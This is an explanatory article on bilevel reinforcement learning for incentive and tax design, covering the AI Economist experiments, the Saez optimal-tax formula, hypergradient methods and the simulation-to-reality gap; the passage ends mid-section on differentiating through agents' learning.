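# Two-level reinforcement learning for incentive design, and the gap between simulation and reality

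## A designer, self-interested agents and a simulator

Incentive design is the problem of choosing taxes, subsidies, fees or payments so that people or machines pursuing their own interests also do what the designer wants. Governments face this problem when they tax fuel, as do ride-hailing platforms when they discount early bookings. Two-level reinforcement learning searches for a solution in a simulation of the setting. Simulated agents learn by trial and error how best to respond to whatever incentive they face, and a second learning process, one level up, searches for the incentive whose consequences score best. The best-known early example is the AI Economist, a Salesforce system that learned income-tax schedules in a small simulated economy.

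The designer sets the incentive, and the agents respond to it. Economists also call the designer a planner or a principal. Game theorists call the designer a leader and the agents followers.

### Why not command, and why not experiment

A designer usually lacks the power to tell everyone what to do, and would lack the knowledge even if it had the power. For example, a government doesn't know what a particular trip is worth to a driver. A fuel tax changes only the cost of the trip and leaves the decision to the driver, who does know.

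Trying out incentives on the real population is slow and expensive, and people are harmed when the incentives fail. A country has one income-tax law at a time and cannot rerun a bad year under a different one. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, point out that empirical methods lack counterfactual data, or records of how people would have behaved under policies that no one adopted. This is a form of the Lucas critique, which warns that behaviour observed under one policy may not persist under another. Existing data are also hard to interpret. For example, cities that raise parking fees may be the ones where traffic was already getting worse, so a simple comparison of cities would make the fees appear to cause the traffic. Platforms are better placed than governments because they can test a discount on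 a sample of customers, but a small test reveals little about what happens when every customer gets the discount and there are too few cars.

In principle, a simulator removes these obstacles. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts econometricians, who mostly work with observational data, with reinforcement learning researchers, who have "simulator omnipotence". These researchers control the process that generates the data, so they can vary anything in it and easily produce millions of simulated histories. The kind of algorithm that Trott and colleagues use learns only from interaction and typically needs a great many samples, and no real population would accept thousands of randomly chosen tax codes.

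Economists had long simulated populations with agent-based models, in which each simulated person or firm follows its own rules and the modeller watches what emerges. Trott and colleagues argue that most such models lacked agents capable of rich strategic behaviour. If the modeller fixes a worker's day at eight hours, the worker will work eight hours under any tax. Learning agents are attractive because the modeller writes down what the worker wants, and the simulation computes how many hours the worker would choose, even under a tax that has never existed. But the realism of the simulation then depends more on the wants the modeller assumes, and Trott and colleagues concede that utility is hard to measure and that people may not act as if they were maximising a stylised version of it. For the rest of the simulator, the modeller relies on calibration, which means fitting its parameters to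 real data.

### Learners, games and rules

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step, the program observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. In a simulated labour market, the state might include a worker's wage and savings, the action might be hours of work, and the reward might be the resulting gain in the worker's well-being.

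Reinforcement learning estimates the value of actions from sampled experience, so the learner does not need the equations that govern its environment. Dynamic programming, the older method for such problems, requires those equations in advance. Rawat explains that reinforcement learning suits problems where it is easier to build a simulator than to specify a solvable model. However, its guarantees are weaker, and an algorithm can settle on a poor policy without any indication that the policy is poor.

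The word "policy" is ambiguous here, because it can mean a government's decision, as in "public policy", or an agent's rule of behaviour, which maps observations to actions. A subsidy that rises automatically with unemployment is a policy in both senses, since it is a government decision that maps an observation (the unemployment rate) to an action (the subsidy paid), so it matters whose policy is meant.

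When several learners share an environment, the model becomes a Markov game, in which the next state depends on all their actions and each learner receives its own reward. Trott and colleagues model incentive design this way, with several agents and one designer. An agent's reward at each step is the increase in its utility, the economist's measure of how well off it is. The designer's reward is the increase in social welfare, a measure of the common good that varies by study and is often the sum of everyone's utility. An agent's best response is the behaviour that serves it best, given the incentive and what the others do. When everyone is best responding at once, the game is in a Nash equilibrium.

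In a Stackelberg game, named after the German economist who described it in 1934, a leader commits to a choice and the followers respond after seeing it. Committing first can give the leader a much better result than choosing at the same time as the follower. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a game in which the leader has two actions, and action A gives it one unit more than action B whatever the follower does. If both players choose at once, the leader takes A, the follower gives its own best reply, and the leader gets 2. Suppose instead that the leader publicly commits to picking A or B with equal probability. The follower is then indifferent between its two replies, and if it gives the one the leader prefers, the leader gets 3.5 on average. The leader gains only because the follower changes its reply, which the follower does only because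 it sees the commitment and believes it. A government that announces a tax schedule before people decide how much to work is in the leader's position.

Mechanism design takes this advantage to its limit because the designer picks the rules of the game. The economist starts from the desired outcome and works backwards to rules under which self-interested players will produce it. The second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the runner-up's bid, is a famous success. A bidder who values the item at 10 and faces a rival bid of 7 pays 7 whether it bids 10 or 12, and would miss a worthwhile purchase by bidding 5, so it may as well bid its true value. Solutions this neat are rare. Trott and colleagues noted in 2021 that even auctions with two items and several bidders were not fully understood analytically, and this scarcity is a large part of the case for using computers to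 search for rules.

### The two-level problem

Write x for the incentive, a for the agents' behaviour and W for social welfare. The designer's problem is to

choose x to maximise W(x, a*(x)),

where a*(x) is the agents' best response to x. With a single agent whose payoff is U(a, x), a*(x) is simply the a that makes U largest. With several agents who affect one another, a*(x) is an equilibrium: each agent's part of it maximises that agent's own payoff, given x and the other agents' parts. The agents' problem therefore sits inside the designer's problem as a constraint. The designer may pick any x it likes, but it has to take the behaviour that comes with it.

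In reinforcement learning, W can be any quantity that the simulator can compute, even one with no convenient formula. This is an advantage over analytical methods that need a smooth objective. Reinforcement learning does not help decide what W should be, which is why Trott and colleagues call their work descriptive rather than normative.

The incentive x can be a single fee, a long table of payments or the parameters of a policy by which the designer reacts to events. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) uses a table. The designer pays agent i a non-negative amount x(i, s, a) each time it takes action a in state s, and the agent maximises its original reward plus the payment. The designer maximises the value of the agents' joint behaviour minus a weighted cost of the payments. One motivating example is a ride-sharing platform that rewards passengers for early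 bookings or frequent use. The paper assumes that no agent's action affects another agent's state, so each agent can solve its own problem separately, and only the designer's objective depends on their combined choices. This assumption is reasonable for passengers choosing ride plans but not for drivers on a crowded road, who slow each other down.

An agent may have several equally good best responses, so the designer's problem is incomplete without a rule for which one the agent picks. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour, and in a weak one it breaks them against the designer. Wei and colleagues solve the strong version, which they consider right for agents that are willing to cooperate with the designer when doing so doesn't lower their own payoff. The rule matters because good incentives often create exact ties. A designer who pays for effort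 wants to pay the smallest amount that works, and at that amount the agent is indifferent between working and not working. In Garrido-Merchán's game, the leader gets 1.5 instead of 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie against the leader.

One can also avoid ties by assuming that agents act with a little randomness. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) does this through entropy regularisation, a bonus the agent receives for spreading its choices over several actions. The agent's response then shifts gradually as the incentive changes, whereas a strict maximiser would jump from one action to another. The designer in that paper also has broader control than a payment would give, because it sets a configuration of the environment, which can alter how one state leads to the next.

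### A fee on resource use

A small example contains all of these parts and has an exact solution. Many identical agents draw on a shared resource, say water from an aquifer. Each picks an amount of use a, which brings it a benefit of b·a − a²/2, so that each further unit is worth less than the one before. The designer charges a fee τ on every unit. The agent's payoff is

b·a − a²/2 − τ·a.

One more unit of use changes this payoff by b − a − τ. The agent's best response to the fee is to increase its use until this change reaches zero, at a = b − τ.

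Each unit also does harm h to the other agents, which the user ignores. The fee itself is only a transfer: the designer collects what the agents pay and can hand it back, so it cancels out of the total. Welfare per agent is therefore

b·a − a²/2 − h·a.

With b = 10 and h = 4, five possible fees give the following results.

| Fee τ | Use a | Benefit to the user | Harm to others | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
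| 0 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| 6 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 18 | 8 | 10 |

Calculus gives the best fee without testing each one. An extra unit of use changes welfare by b − h − a, and raising the fee by one unit lowers use by one unit, so welfare changes with the fee at the rate −(b − h − a), which equals h − τ because a = b − τ. Welfare rises with the fee while the fee is smaller than the harm and falls once it is larger, so the best fee is τ = h = 4. Each agent then uses 6 units, and the last unit is worth 4 to the agent, the same as the harm it does.

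Without a fee, each agent enjoys a benefit of 50 and suffers 40 in harm from the others, which leaves 10. With the fee at 4, it enjoys 42, suffers 24, pays 24 in fees and gets 24 back, which leaves 18. The rebate has to be an equal share for everyone, because an agent that simply had its own fees refunded would have no reason to cut its use. A private platform that pays its agents from its own funds would count those payments as a cost, which is why Wei and colleagues subtract them from their designer's objective.

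Economists call a charge of this sort a Pigouvian tax. Garrido-Merchán gives the classic case in which the agents also affect one another's choices. Drivers can take a road with a fixed travel cost of 1 or a congestible road whose cost equals the share of traffic on it. The congestible road never costs more than 1, so everyone takes it and has a travel cost of 1. Splitting the traffic evenly would lower the average to 0.75. A toll equal to the congestion each driver causes produces this split, because it doubles the perceived cost of the congestible road and drivers spread out until the two roads seem equally costly. The designer has to predict this equilibrium. If it predicted only how a single driver would respond to the toll with the old traffic in place, it would compare a perceived cost of 2 with a cost of 1 and wrongly conclude that everyone would abandon the congestible road.

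### Why the agents' changing rewards make learning hard

Trott and colleagues explain why the tax problem differs from Go, where reinforcement learning had reached superhuman play before anyone applied it to taxes. The rule for winning at Go never changes, so a better way of playing stays better, whereas in the two-level problem each change of x changes what the agents are optimising.

The resource fee shows the effect on both the agent and the designer. Suppose an agent has learned to use 10 units when there is no fee, and the designer then introduces the best fee, which is 4. If the agent still uses 10 units, it earns 10 after the fee, but it would earn 18 by using 6. If the designer measures welfare immediately after introducing the fee, use and welfare are both still 10, so the fee appears to have done nothing. Because the fee is a transfer, it can raise welfare only by changing behaviour,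 so a designer that treats behaviour as fixed will never find a reason to charge it.

The clean solution is to nest the agents' learning inside the designer's. The designer fixes an incentive, trains the agents until they stop improving, scores the result, then changes the incentive and repeats. Garrido-Merchán treats the designer's slower updating as part of the model rather than an implementation detail, because two learners that update at the same rate are playing a simultaneous game, which has a different solution. Nesting takes a lot of computation, since every candidate incentive needs its own round of training, and within each round every agent is adapting to others that are still learning.

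Researchers therefore often let both levels learn together, but then, as Rawat describes for the AI Economist, each side's learning problem shifts whenever the other side's policy does. Trott and colleagues warn that such learning can be highly unstable and acknowledge that there are few theoretical guarantees of finding an exact equilibrium. Even if a run settles down, it may not have reached an equilibrium. Rawat, who reviewed the use of reinforcement learning in macroeconomics, concludes that "convergence" there generally means that training stopped changing the policy. It seldom comes with a proof that the result is an equilibrium of the model. The welfare that a study reports for a learned incentive may therefore depend on agents that had not finished adapting to it.

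### Two uses of "bilevel"

Researchers use "bilevel", which means the same as "two-level", for two different problems. In incentive design, the upper level is a designer and the lower level consists of agents with their own interests. In *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) use the word for a problem with no conflict of interest, where the upper level is the parameters of a simulator and the lower level is a policy that learns inside it.

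Because real-world trials are expensive, engineers often train a policy in simulation and then deploy it. The deployed policy often performs worse than it did in the simulator, a shortfall known as the simulation-to-reality gap. Anand and colleagues trace much of this gap to the fact that engineers build simulators to predict accurately but want policies that perform well, and the simulator that predicts best is not necessarily the one that trains the best policy. The inner level of their method trains a policy in a simulator with parameters θ, and the outer level adjusts θ to raise the reward that policy earns in the real environment. This adjustment can make the simulator less realistic if doing so produces a better policy. The idea is at an early stage, and Anand and colleagues have illustrated it only on simple simulated examples.

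The important difference for incentives is that Anand and colleagues score the outer level in the real environment, while a designer who searches in a simulator scores it in the simulator. The designer maximises the simulated W at the simulated a*(x), and no step of the search compares either with reality. The search will therefore continue even if the simulator has a parameter wrong, omits a mechanism or contains agents that respond differently from real ones. Such errors may even steer the search, since an incentive that the simulator overrates is more likely to score highest.

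## Tax experiments in which designer and agents learn together

*The AI Economist* trains its designer and agents together, so its training procedure has to control the resulting instability. Zheng, Trott and colleagues published three versions under this main title. The 2020 version introduced the method, the 2021 version redesigned the experiments and made the comparison with the rival tax fairer, and the peer-reviewed 2022 version added an analysis of how the training behaves.

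### What each side maximises

Most of the experiments use Gather-Trade-Build, a simulated world in which agents collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and combine one unit of each to build a house, which earns more coins. Zheng and colleagues give an agent that has accumulated C coins and done L units of labour the utility

(C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L, with η = 0.23.

The first part grows more slowly as C rises, so an extra coin is worth less to a richer agent. Building a house adds 2.1 units of labour. Suppose an agent with 100 coins already has the materials for a house that pays 10. The 10 coins would add about 3.4 to its utility, which is more than the labour, so it builds. Under a 60% marginal tax in a four-agent economy, it would keep 4 coins and get back 1.5 as its quarter of the revenue. Those 5.5 coins would add only about 1.9, which is less than the labour, so it doesn't build.

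The designer maximises one of two measures of social welfare. One, which Zheng and colleagues call utilitarian, is an average of the agents' utilities weighted inversely to income, so an agent with 20 coins counts five times as much as one with 100. The classic utilitarian sum weights everyone equally.

The other measure multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 minus a normalised Gini index, which runs from 0, when one agent owns everything, to 1, when all own the same amount. If four agents hold 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins, equality is 0.4 and the score is 0.4 × 100 = 40. If a tax changes the holdings to 15, 15, 15 and 45, the total falls to 90 but equality rises to 0.67, so the score rises to 60. The measure does not include labour, so a tax that made everyone work harder for a few more coins could score well while leaving the agents worse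 off.

The designer sets incentives through an income tax with seven brackets. Zheng and colleagues took the brackets from the US federal schedule, treating 1,000 dollars as one coin. An agent that earns 50 coins in a year pays the first bracket's rate on its first 9.7 coins, the second bracket's rate on the next 29.8 and the third bracket's rate on the rest. The simulator then divides the revenue equally among all agents. In the 2021 version, the designer picks each rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, which allows about 1.8 billion different schedules. It observes prices, trades, holdings and past incomes, but not skill. If it could observe skill, it might tax skill directly without discouraging effort, which would remove the central difficulty of income taxation.

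### How the training keeps both learners stable

Each side's policy is a neural network. Zheng and colleagues train both with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that makes well-rewarded actions more likely while limiting how far any single update can change the policy. The agents would probably learn to do nothing if everything were introduced at once, and the training procedure is largely designed to prevent this.

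Training begins with a phase without taxes, in which labour costs start low and rise gradually. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. Nearly everything it does requires labour, but it earns coins only if it happens to collect materials and then sell them or build with them. At full labour costs, its early experience would be almost entirely negative, and it would settle on staying idle, which would give it no experience from which to learn anything better. Low labour costs give it time to discover how to earn. This phase lasts 50 million steps according to the paper's text, but 25 million according to its table of settings.

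Taxes come next, with a ceiling on marginal rates that rises from 10% to 100% over 27 million steps. The ceiling limits early mistakes by the designer, which is untrained at this point and might otherwise choose rates close to 100% by chance. Such rates would make work pointless, and agents that had just learned to work would learn to stop.

During the same period, Zheng and colleagues keep the designer's taxes close to random by adding a large entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices. The agents can see the current tax rates, so after training under thousands of schedules they learn a general rule for how to respond to them. In the notation of the two-level problem, their network learns to approximate the whole function a*(x), whereas training under a single tax would teach it only the function's value at that tax. When the designer later changes the schedule, the agents already have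 a reasonable response, so the designer can observe something close to the schedule's real effect without waiting for them to relearn.

The entropy bonus then shrinks, and the designer starts to optimise in earnest at roughly 30 million steps. Both sides then adapt to each other for the rest of a billion-step phase. Zheng and colleagues found that the designer failed to improve if the bonus shrank too quickly. A designer that starts early learns from the welfare produced by agents that have not yet learned to work under a given tax, so it may reject a good one.

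The agents also learn faster than the designer. In the 2021 settings, the agents' network gets 40 updates per round of experience and the designer's gets 4, and the agents' learning rate is three times as high. This provides some of the separation in speed that nesting would. Garrido-Merchán describes the AI Economist as nested reinforcement learning, but the 2020 paper says explicitly that its "inner" and "outer" loops do not mean that training is nested. The procedure reduces the instability but does not remove it, and social welfare still swings widely early in training before settling above the level reached under the rival taxes.

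### A check against the Saez formula

A learned tax is easiest to judge where theory already supplies the answer. In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best marginal tax rate at each income z in an economy where everyone decides once how much to work:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z)·e(z)).

If the designer slightly raises the tax rate on the slice of income around z, everyone who earns more than z pays a little extra, and the money goes into the shared rebate. G(z) is the average weight the designer gives to a coin held by those higher earners, on a scale where the population average is 1. The gain from moving a coin from them to everyone is therefore 1 − G(z).

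People who earn about z now keep less of each extra coin, so they work less and pay less tax. This loss of revenue is larger when many people earn around z relative to the number who earn more, and when they respond strongly. The first factor is measured by α(z). The second is measured by the elasticity e(z), the percentage by which income rises when the share that people keep rises by 1%. With G = 0.4, α = 2 and e = 0.4, for example, the best rate is 0.6/1.4, or 43%.

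Zheng and colleagues tested their method in a one-step economy that fits these assumptions. Each of 100 agents chooses once how many hours to work. Hourly wages range from 1.24 to 159.1, and the utility of an agent that works l hours is its income after tax and rebate minus 0.0005·l^3.5. This function gives every agent an elasticity of 1/(3.5 − 1) = 0.4. The learned schedule closely matched the Saez schedule, and the small difference in welfare between them was not statistically significant over five runs. A version of the US federal schedule and an economy without taxes both did substantially worse.

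The match is good evidence that the training procedure can find a known optimum. But this case is easy, because no agent's choice of hours depends on what the others do and the agents have no later year to plan for.

### Results in Gather-Trade-Build

Gather-Trade-Build adds both complications. Each run has 10 tax years of 100 steps, and the designer can change the rates at the start of each year. The 4 or 10 agents share a grid map and differ in building skill, so one earns 10 coins for a house that would earn another up to 30. In simulations without taxes, the agents took on roles that nobody had programmed. Low-skilled agents learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled agent learned to buy materials and build.

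Saez's formula was not derived for such an economy, but one can still apply it to the incomes the agents report. Zheng and colleagues used the resulting tax as their main baseline. On a map with four connected quadrants and four agents, the learned tax beat the Saez tax by just over 8% on the utilitarian measure and 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%. The learned tax also scored highest on four other maps, where water cut some agents off from the wood, but on one of these its lead over the US schedule on equality times productivity was not statistically significant.

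With four agents, the learned schedule had its highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest in the brackets on either side, so it was neither progressive (rates rising with income) nor regressive (rates falling). Compared with the other taxes, it moved 46% more wealth from the most skilled agent to the rest, and the low-skilled agents earned 9% more from trading. Zheng and colleagues say that these economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the rates. This would be a serious drawback for a government that had to defend its tax code to voters.

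The schedules were at least reproducible. Zheng and colleagues found a median distance of 0.15 between schedules learned in runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, against 0.57 for runs with different maps, populations or objectives. They present the difference as a sign that the method adapts to its setting. It also means that the best tax depends on details such as which agents live near the wood, so a designer who gets these details wrong in the simulator will learn a tax suited to a different economy.

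### Tax gaming

Agents with high incomes learned to pay less tax by alternating between years of high and low income. This works when the marginal rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 160 coins and 10% on anything above. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 64 coins each year, or 128 in total. If it earns nothing in one year and 320 coins in the other, it pays 64 + 16 = 80.

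Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming and distinguish it from tax evasion, which is impossible in the simulator because agents cannot hide income. Agents gamed the learned tax and the Saez tax but not the US schedule, whose rising rates penalise anyone who bunches income into one year. The learned tax lost more revenue as gaming increased, but still collected the most overall.

Gaming is probably the best demonstration of what learning agents contribute. A modeller who wrote fixed rules for the workers would have had to think of the loophole first, and Saez's formula cannot represent it because the formula covers a single period. But the agents can only find loopholes that use the actions the simulator offers. Real high earners can also emigrate, hire accountants or reclassify their income, and a tax that withstands gaming in Gather-Trade-Build has not been tested against any of these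 responses.

### Why the measured elasticity gave a worse tax

Saez's formula requires a value for the elasticity, which economists usually estimate from data. Zheng and colleagues estimated it from simulated data. They trained agents under a range of flat taxes, recorded total income under each, and regressed the logarithm of income on the logarithm of the share that agents keep. This gave an elasticity of about 0.87. They then tried many values in the formula and trained agents under each resulting tax. Welfare was highest on both measures with an elasticity of about 3.

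With G = 0.4 and α = 2, as in the earlier example, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a marginal tax rate of 26% and an elasticity of 3 gives 9%.

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to trade. In the four-agent economy, only the most skilled agent, the builder, earns enough to reach the bracket between 204 and 510 coins. When the rate in that bracket rises, the builder buys less wood and stone. Prices and trading volume fall, and the two least skilled agents, the gatherers, lose income even though the higher rate never applies to them. Saez's formula includes the revenue lost when the builder earns less, but it leaves out the gatherers' loss because it assumes that people respond independently. That loss reduces welfare substantially because the gatherers are poor. Raising the elasticity to 3 lowers the rates the formula gives, which roughly compensates for the omitted loss.

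The flat-tax regression could not have revealed this. Because it uses the total income of all agents, it captures the overall decline in activity when everyone's rate rises together, but not how one bracket's rate affects people in another bracket, which a designer of a bracketed tax needs to know.

Trade may not be the whole explanation, since agents in Gather-Trade-Build can also move income between years, and Zheng and colleagues used one elasticity for all income levels. Repeating the search with trading disabled would help separate these causes. Either way, the value of 3 corrects for a structural error, meaning a mechanism that the model lacks, and does not measure how sensitive anyone is to taxes. The value estimated from data produced the worse tax because the model was wrong.

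The choice of elasticity also affects how to interpret the headline results. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues reported that the learned tax beat the Saez tax by 16% on equality times productivity, but they had taken the elasticity for the Saez tax from a regression. In 2021, they reported a 12% gain over a Saez tax with the best elasticity they could find. The later comparison is fairer, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because other details of the economy changed between the versions.

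### How much the experiments establish

The learned taxes performed well with agents that had trained alongside them. Zheng and colleagues measured welfare over the last 3,000 episodes of training, so they tested the designer on the same agents it had adapted to. They had also trained the designer directly on the welfare measure used to compare the taxes, whereas Saez's formula solves a simpler, one-period problem. The learned tax should therefore have some advantage.

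These results do not prove that the agents and the designer reached an equilibrium. The 2020 paper acknowledges that computing equilibria is infeasible in such a complex environment, and relies instead on behaviour that looks sensible. Similar tax schedules across runs are reassuring, but runs that share a training procedure may also share its flaws.

*The AI Economist* also claims to escape the Lucas critique because its agents adapt to each new policy. This is true inside the simulator, but it holds for real people only if they have the assumed utility function and no important options beyond moving, gathering, trading and building. Rawat similarly calls the results "suggestive rather than decisive" because the ranking of the taxes depends on the chosen welfare measure and on people not responding in ways the simulator leaves out.

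Another criticism is that the agents all share one neural network and behave differently only because they observe different skills, holdings and surroundings. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a study of how trade arises among learning agents, points out that no agent can then learn a behaviour earlier or better than its competitors. Sharing a network also makes it easier for the agents to arrive at a common convention. It gives every simulated taxpayer access to the same learned tricks, whereas in a real population some people find a loophole years before others and many never find it.

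Zheng and colleagues say that the taxes are not ready for real use, that future simulators need to be calibrated to real data, and that policies need to be robust to the gap between simulation and reality. But in 2020 they did try one learned tax schedule on human players, in a simplified version of the game.

### Larger economies and language-model workers

*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) builds on the Gather-Trade-Build simulator to compare systems of government. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) extends the tax game to several groups.

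A 2022 simulated economy by Curry and colleagues provides some independent support for gradual training. As Rawat describes it, 100 workers who are also consumers, 10 firms and a government all learn together. When consumers, firms and government were not introduced in stages, the agents learned only trivial behaviour. Curry and colleagues also tested for equilibrium more directly, by freezing every policy except one and retraining that one to see how much it could gain. A small gain suggests that the economy is near an equilibrium, although the retraining might miss a better deviation. In one variant, they found several approximate equilibria that differed in kind. If real economies are like this, a designer has to know which equilibrium people will settle into as well as how they respond to a tax.

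*LLM Economist* (2025) replaces the small neural networks with language models, both for the workers and for the designer. Timing was again a problem. When the designer changed taxes every 5 or 10 steps, the workers had too little time to adapt, and welfare stalled below 65% of the best achievable level. The designer's prompt also mattered. When it included instructions both to explore new tax schedules and to keep those that worked, welfare reached 84.9% of that level.

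The largest reported gains come from TaxAI, a simulator that Mi and colleagues built and calibrated to US data, with saving, firms and a financial sector. Rawat reports that a 2025 method by Mi and colleagues trains a government together with 1,000 households, and that the learned policy yields four times the output per person of the Saez tax and nineteen times that of the 2022 US federal income tax. It is hard to believe that a different tax schedule would make the United States nineteen times as productive. A gain this large is better evidence that the simulator exaggerates the effect of taxes than that the learned policy is good.

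## Computing how agents' behaviour changes with the incentive

The designer in *The AI Economist* learned by trying tax schedules and observing the resulting welfare, without estimating how a small change in one rate would alter the agents' behaviour. A designer with such an estimate can compute the hypergradient, which is the derivative of social welfare with respect to the incentive, including the effect of changes in the agents' behaviour. It can then use the hypergradient to decide which way to move the incentive without testing many alternatives.

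### Direct and indirect effects

The incentive x appears twice in the designer's objective W(x, a*(x)), so the chain rule gives the hypergradient two terms:

dW/dx = ∂W/∂x + (∂W/∂a) · (da*/dx).

The first term is the direct effect of the incentive x on welfare, with behaviour held fixed. The second is the indirect effect, which is how much welfare changes with behaviour multiplied by how much behaviour changes with x.

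The difficult part is da*/dx, because the designer rarely has a formula for the best response. The implicit function theorem supplies the derivative without one. At a best response, the agent cannot gain from a small change in a, so ∂U/∂a = 0. This must still hold after the incentive moves slightly and the agent adjusts. Write U_aa for the rate at which ∂U/∂a changes with a, and U_ax for the rate at which it changes with x. The two changes have to cancel:

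U_aa · (da*/dx) + U_ax = 0, so da*/dx = −U_ax / U_aa.

In the resource-fee example, the agent's payoff is 10a − a²/2 − τa. Both U_aa and U_aτ equal −1, so da*/dτ = −1, and each extra unit of fee lowers use by one unit. The fee is a transfer, so its direct effect on welfare is zero. An extra unit of use changes welfare by 10 − 4 − a = 6 − a, so the hypergradient is (6 − a) · (−1) = a − 6. Without a fee, use is 10 and the hypergradient is 4, so the designer should raise the fee. The hypergradient is zero at a = 6, where the fee is 4, as in the earlier table.

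The direct effect matters when the designer cares about fee revenue. Suppose a private operator keeps the fees and wants only to maximise revenue, τa, where use is a = 10 − τ. The direct effect of a higher fee is a, because every unit already in use brings in more. The indirect effect is −τ, because each unit increase in the fee reduces use by one unit, which would have paid τ. The sum is 10 − 2τ, so the best fee is 5. An operator that ignored the indirect effect would keep raising the fee until nobody used the resource.

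With several agents, the designer collects every agent's condition ∂U_i/∂a_i = 0 into one system G(a, x) = 0, and the derivative becomes −(∂G/∂a)⁻¹ (∂G/∂x). The matrix inverse accounts for the agents' reactions to one another. Suppose two neighbours share a well, and each unit one takes lowers the value of every unit the other takes by 0.5. If only one paid the fee and the other's use stayed fixed, the payer's use would fall by 1 for each unit of fee. When both pay, each one's use falls by only 2/3, because each unit of water is worth more to one neighbour when the other uses less.

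For agents whose policies are neural networks, this inverse is rarely practical, because a network with a million parameters gives a matrix with a trillion entries. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation as computationally demanding and potentially unstable. The hypergradient can also be zero even when a different incentive would increase welfare. At a fee of 12, for example, nobody uses the resource, and nobody would start if the fee fell to 11. The hypergradient and welfare are both zero, although a fee of 4 would give a welfare of 18.

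### What goes wrong when responses tie

The implicit function theorem also requires the agent's best response to change smoothly, which fails when an agent switches between equally good actions. Suppose a designer pays p for a task that costs the agent 3 and is worth 10 to the designer. The agent stays idle when p is below 3 and works when p is above 3, so raising p slightly has no effect in the first case and wastes money in the second. At exactly 3, both actions are best responses, the designer gets either 0 or 7 depending on how the agent breaks the tie, and da*/dp does not exist. A designer that starts at p = 0 and follows the slope of its payoff will stay there, because the slope is zero.

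The usual remedy is entropy regularisation, the bonus for spreading choices over several actions. If λ is the strength of the bonus, the agent works with probability

π = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p − 3)/λ)),

which is unique for every p and changes at the rate π(1 − π)/λ. With λ = 1 and a payment of 2, the agent works 27% of the time, and the slope tells the designer to pay more. With λ = 0.1, it works about once in 22,000 times, and the slope is again almost zero.

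The bonus also changes the most profitable payment, which is about 4.5 when λ = 1 and about 3.4 when λ = 0.1, whereas 3 is enough for a strict maximiser that breaks ties favourably. Thoma and colleagues cite results showing that the regularised problem approaches the original one as λ shrinks, but a small λ also brings back the flat slopes that the bonus was supposed to remove. Real people choose somewhat randomly, so a positive λ may be realistic. In that case, the designer should estimate λ from behaviour instead of choosing a value that makes the algorithm work.

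There are four main families of method, and they differ in what the designer needs to know.

| Family | What the designer needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box search | Agents' rewards, or a good substitute, to train simulated agents | Full retraining for each incentive tried |
| Differentiation through learning | Agents' learning rule and current policies | Derivatives through every learning step included |
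| Sampled hypergradients | Samples of near-best responses and the value of λ | Near-complete retraining before each change of incentive |
| Penalty methods | Agents' rewards and their derivatives | Retraining, and small steps when the penalty is large |

### Searching without derivatives

The simplest approach avoids the hypergradient. In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019) train a new set of simulated agents for each incentive the designer tries. They choose each new incentive by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tries the incentive with the largest expected improvement. This search can cross flat regions. In the payment example, it might try 5, find a profit of 5 and continue from there.

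Mguni and colleagues restrict the agents' game to a Markov potential game. When one agent alone changes its policy in such a game, a single function, the same for all agents, changes by exactly the same amount as that agent's own value. Agents who pursue their own interests therefore increase the same function, which helps their learning converge. A standard example is drivers choosing among roads that can become congested.

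Mguni and colleagues claim more than they prove. They argue that any added incentive preserves the potential property, but payments that depend on other agents' choices can destroy it. For example, no potential function would exist if the designer paid agents according to the rules of rock-paper-scissors. They also claim that equilibria change continuously with the incentive, but they prove this only for the agents' values. In the payment example, the agent's value rises continuously from zero as the payment passes 3, while its behaviour jumps from idleness to work.

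Their main test was a network of 8 junctions and 13 roads based on part of London. Drivers wanted to minimise travel time, and the designer set tolls to even out the traffic. After 150 rounds of search, the designer had placed tolls on three roads, and total welfare was clearly higher than without tolls. The welfare curves cover 6,000 training iterations, so if every candidate toll received that many, the search needed 900,000 iterations. The only baseline was the network without tolls. A better comparison would have been a toll equal to the cost of the congestion each driver causes, which economists can often derive without any search.

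In a second test, 2,000 agents chose where to locate, as taxi drivers do. The designer rewarded them for spreading out according to a target distribution, and the mismatch with that target fell almost to zero within 200 trials. Handling 2,000 agents is less demanding than it sounds, because each agent's reward depended only on its own position and movement and on how crowded its location was. The number of adjustable incentives usually limits Bayesian optimisation more, since each one adds a dimension to search.

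### Differentiating through the agents' learning

If the designer knows how agents learn, it can calculate how the incentive affects their next update. Suppose the agent in the resource example adjusts its use by a tenth of the slope of its payoff at each step:

a_new = a + 0.1 · (10 − a − τ).

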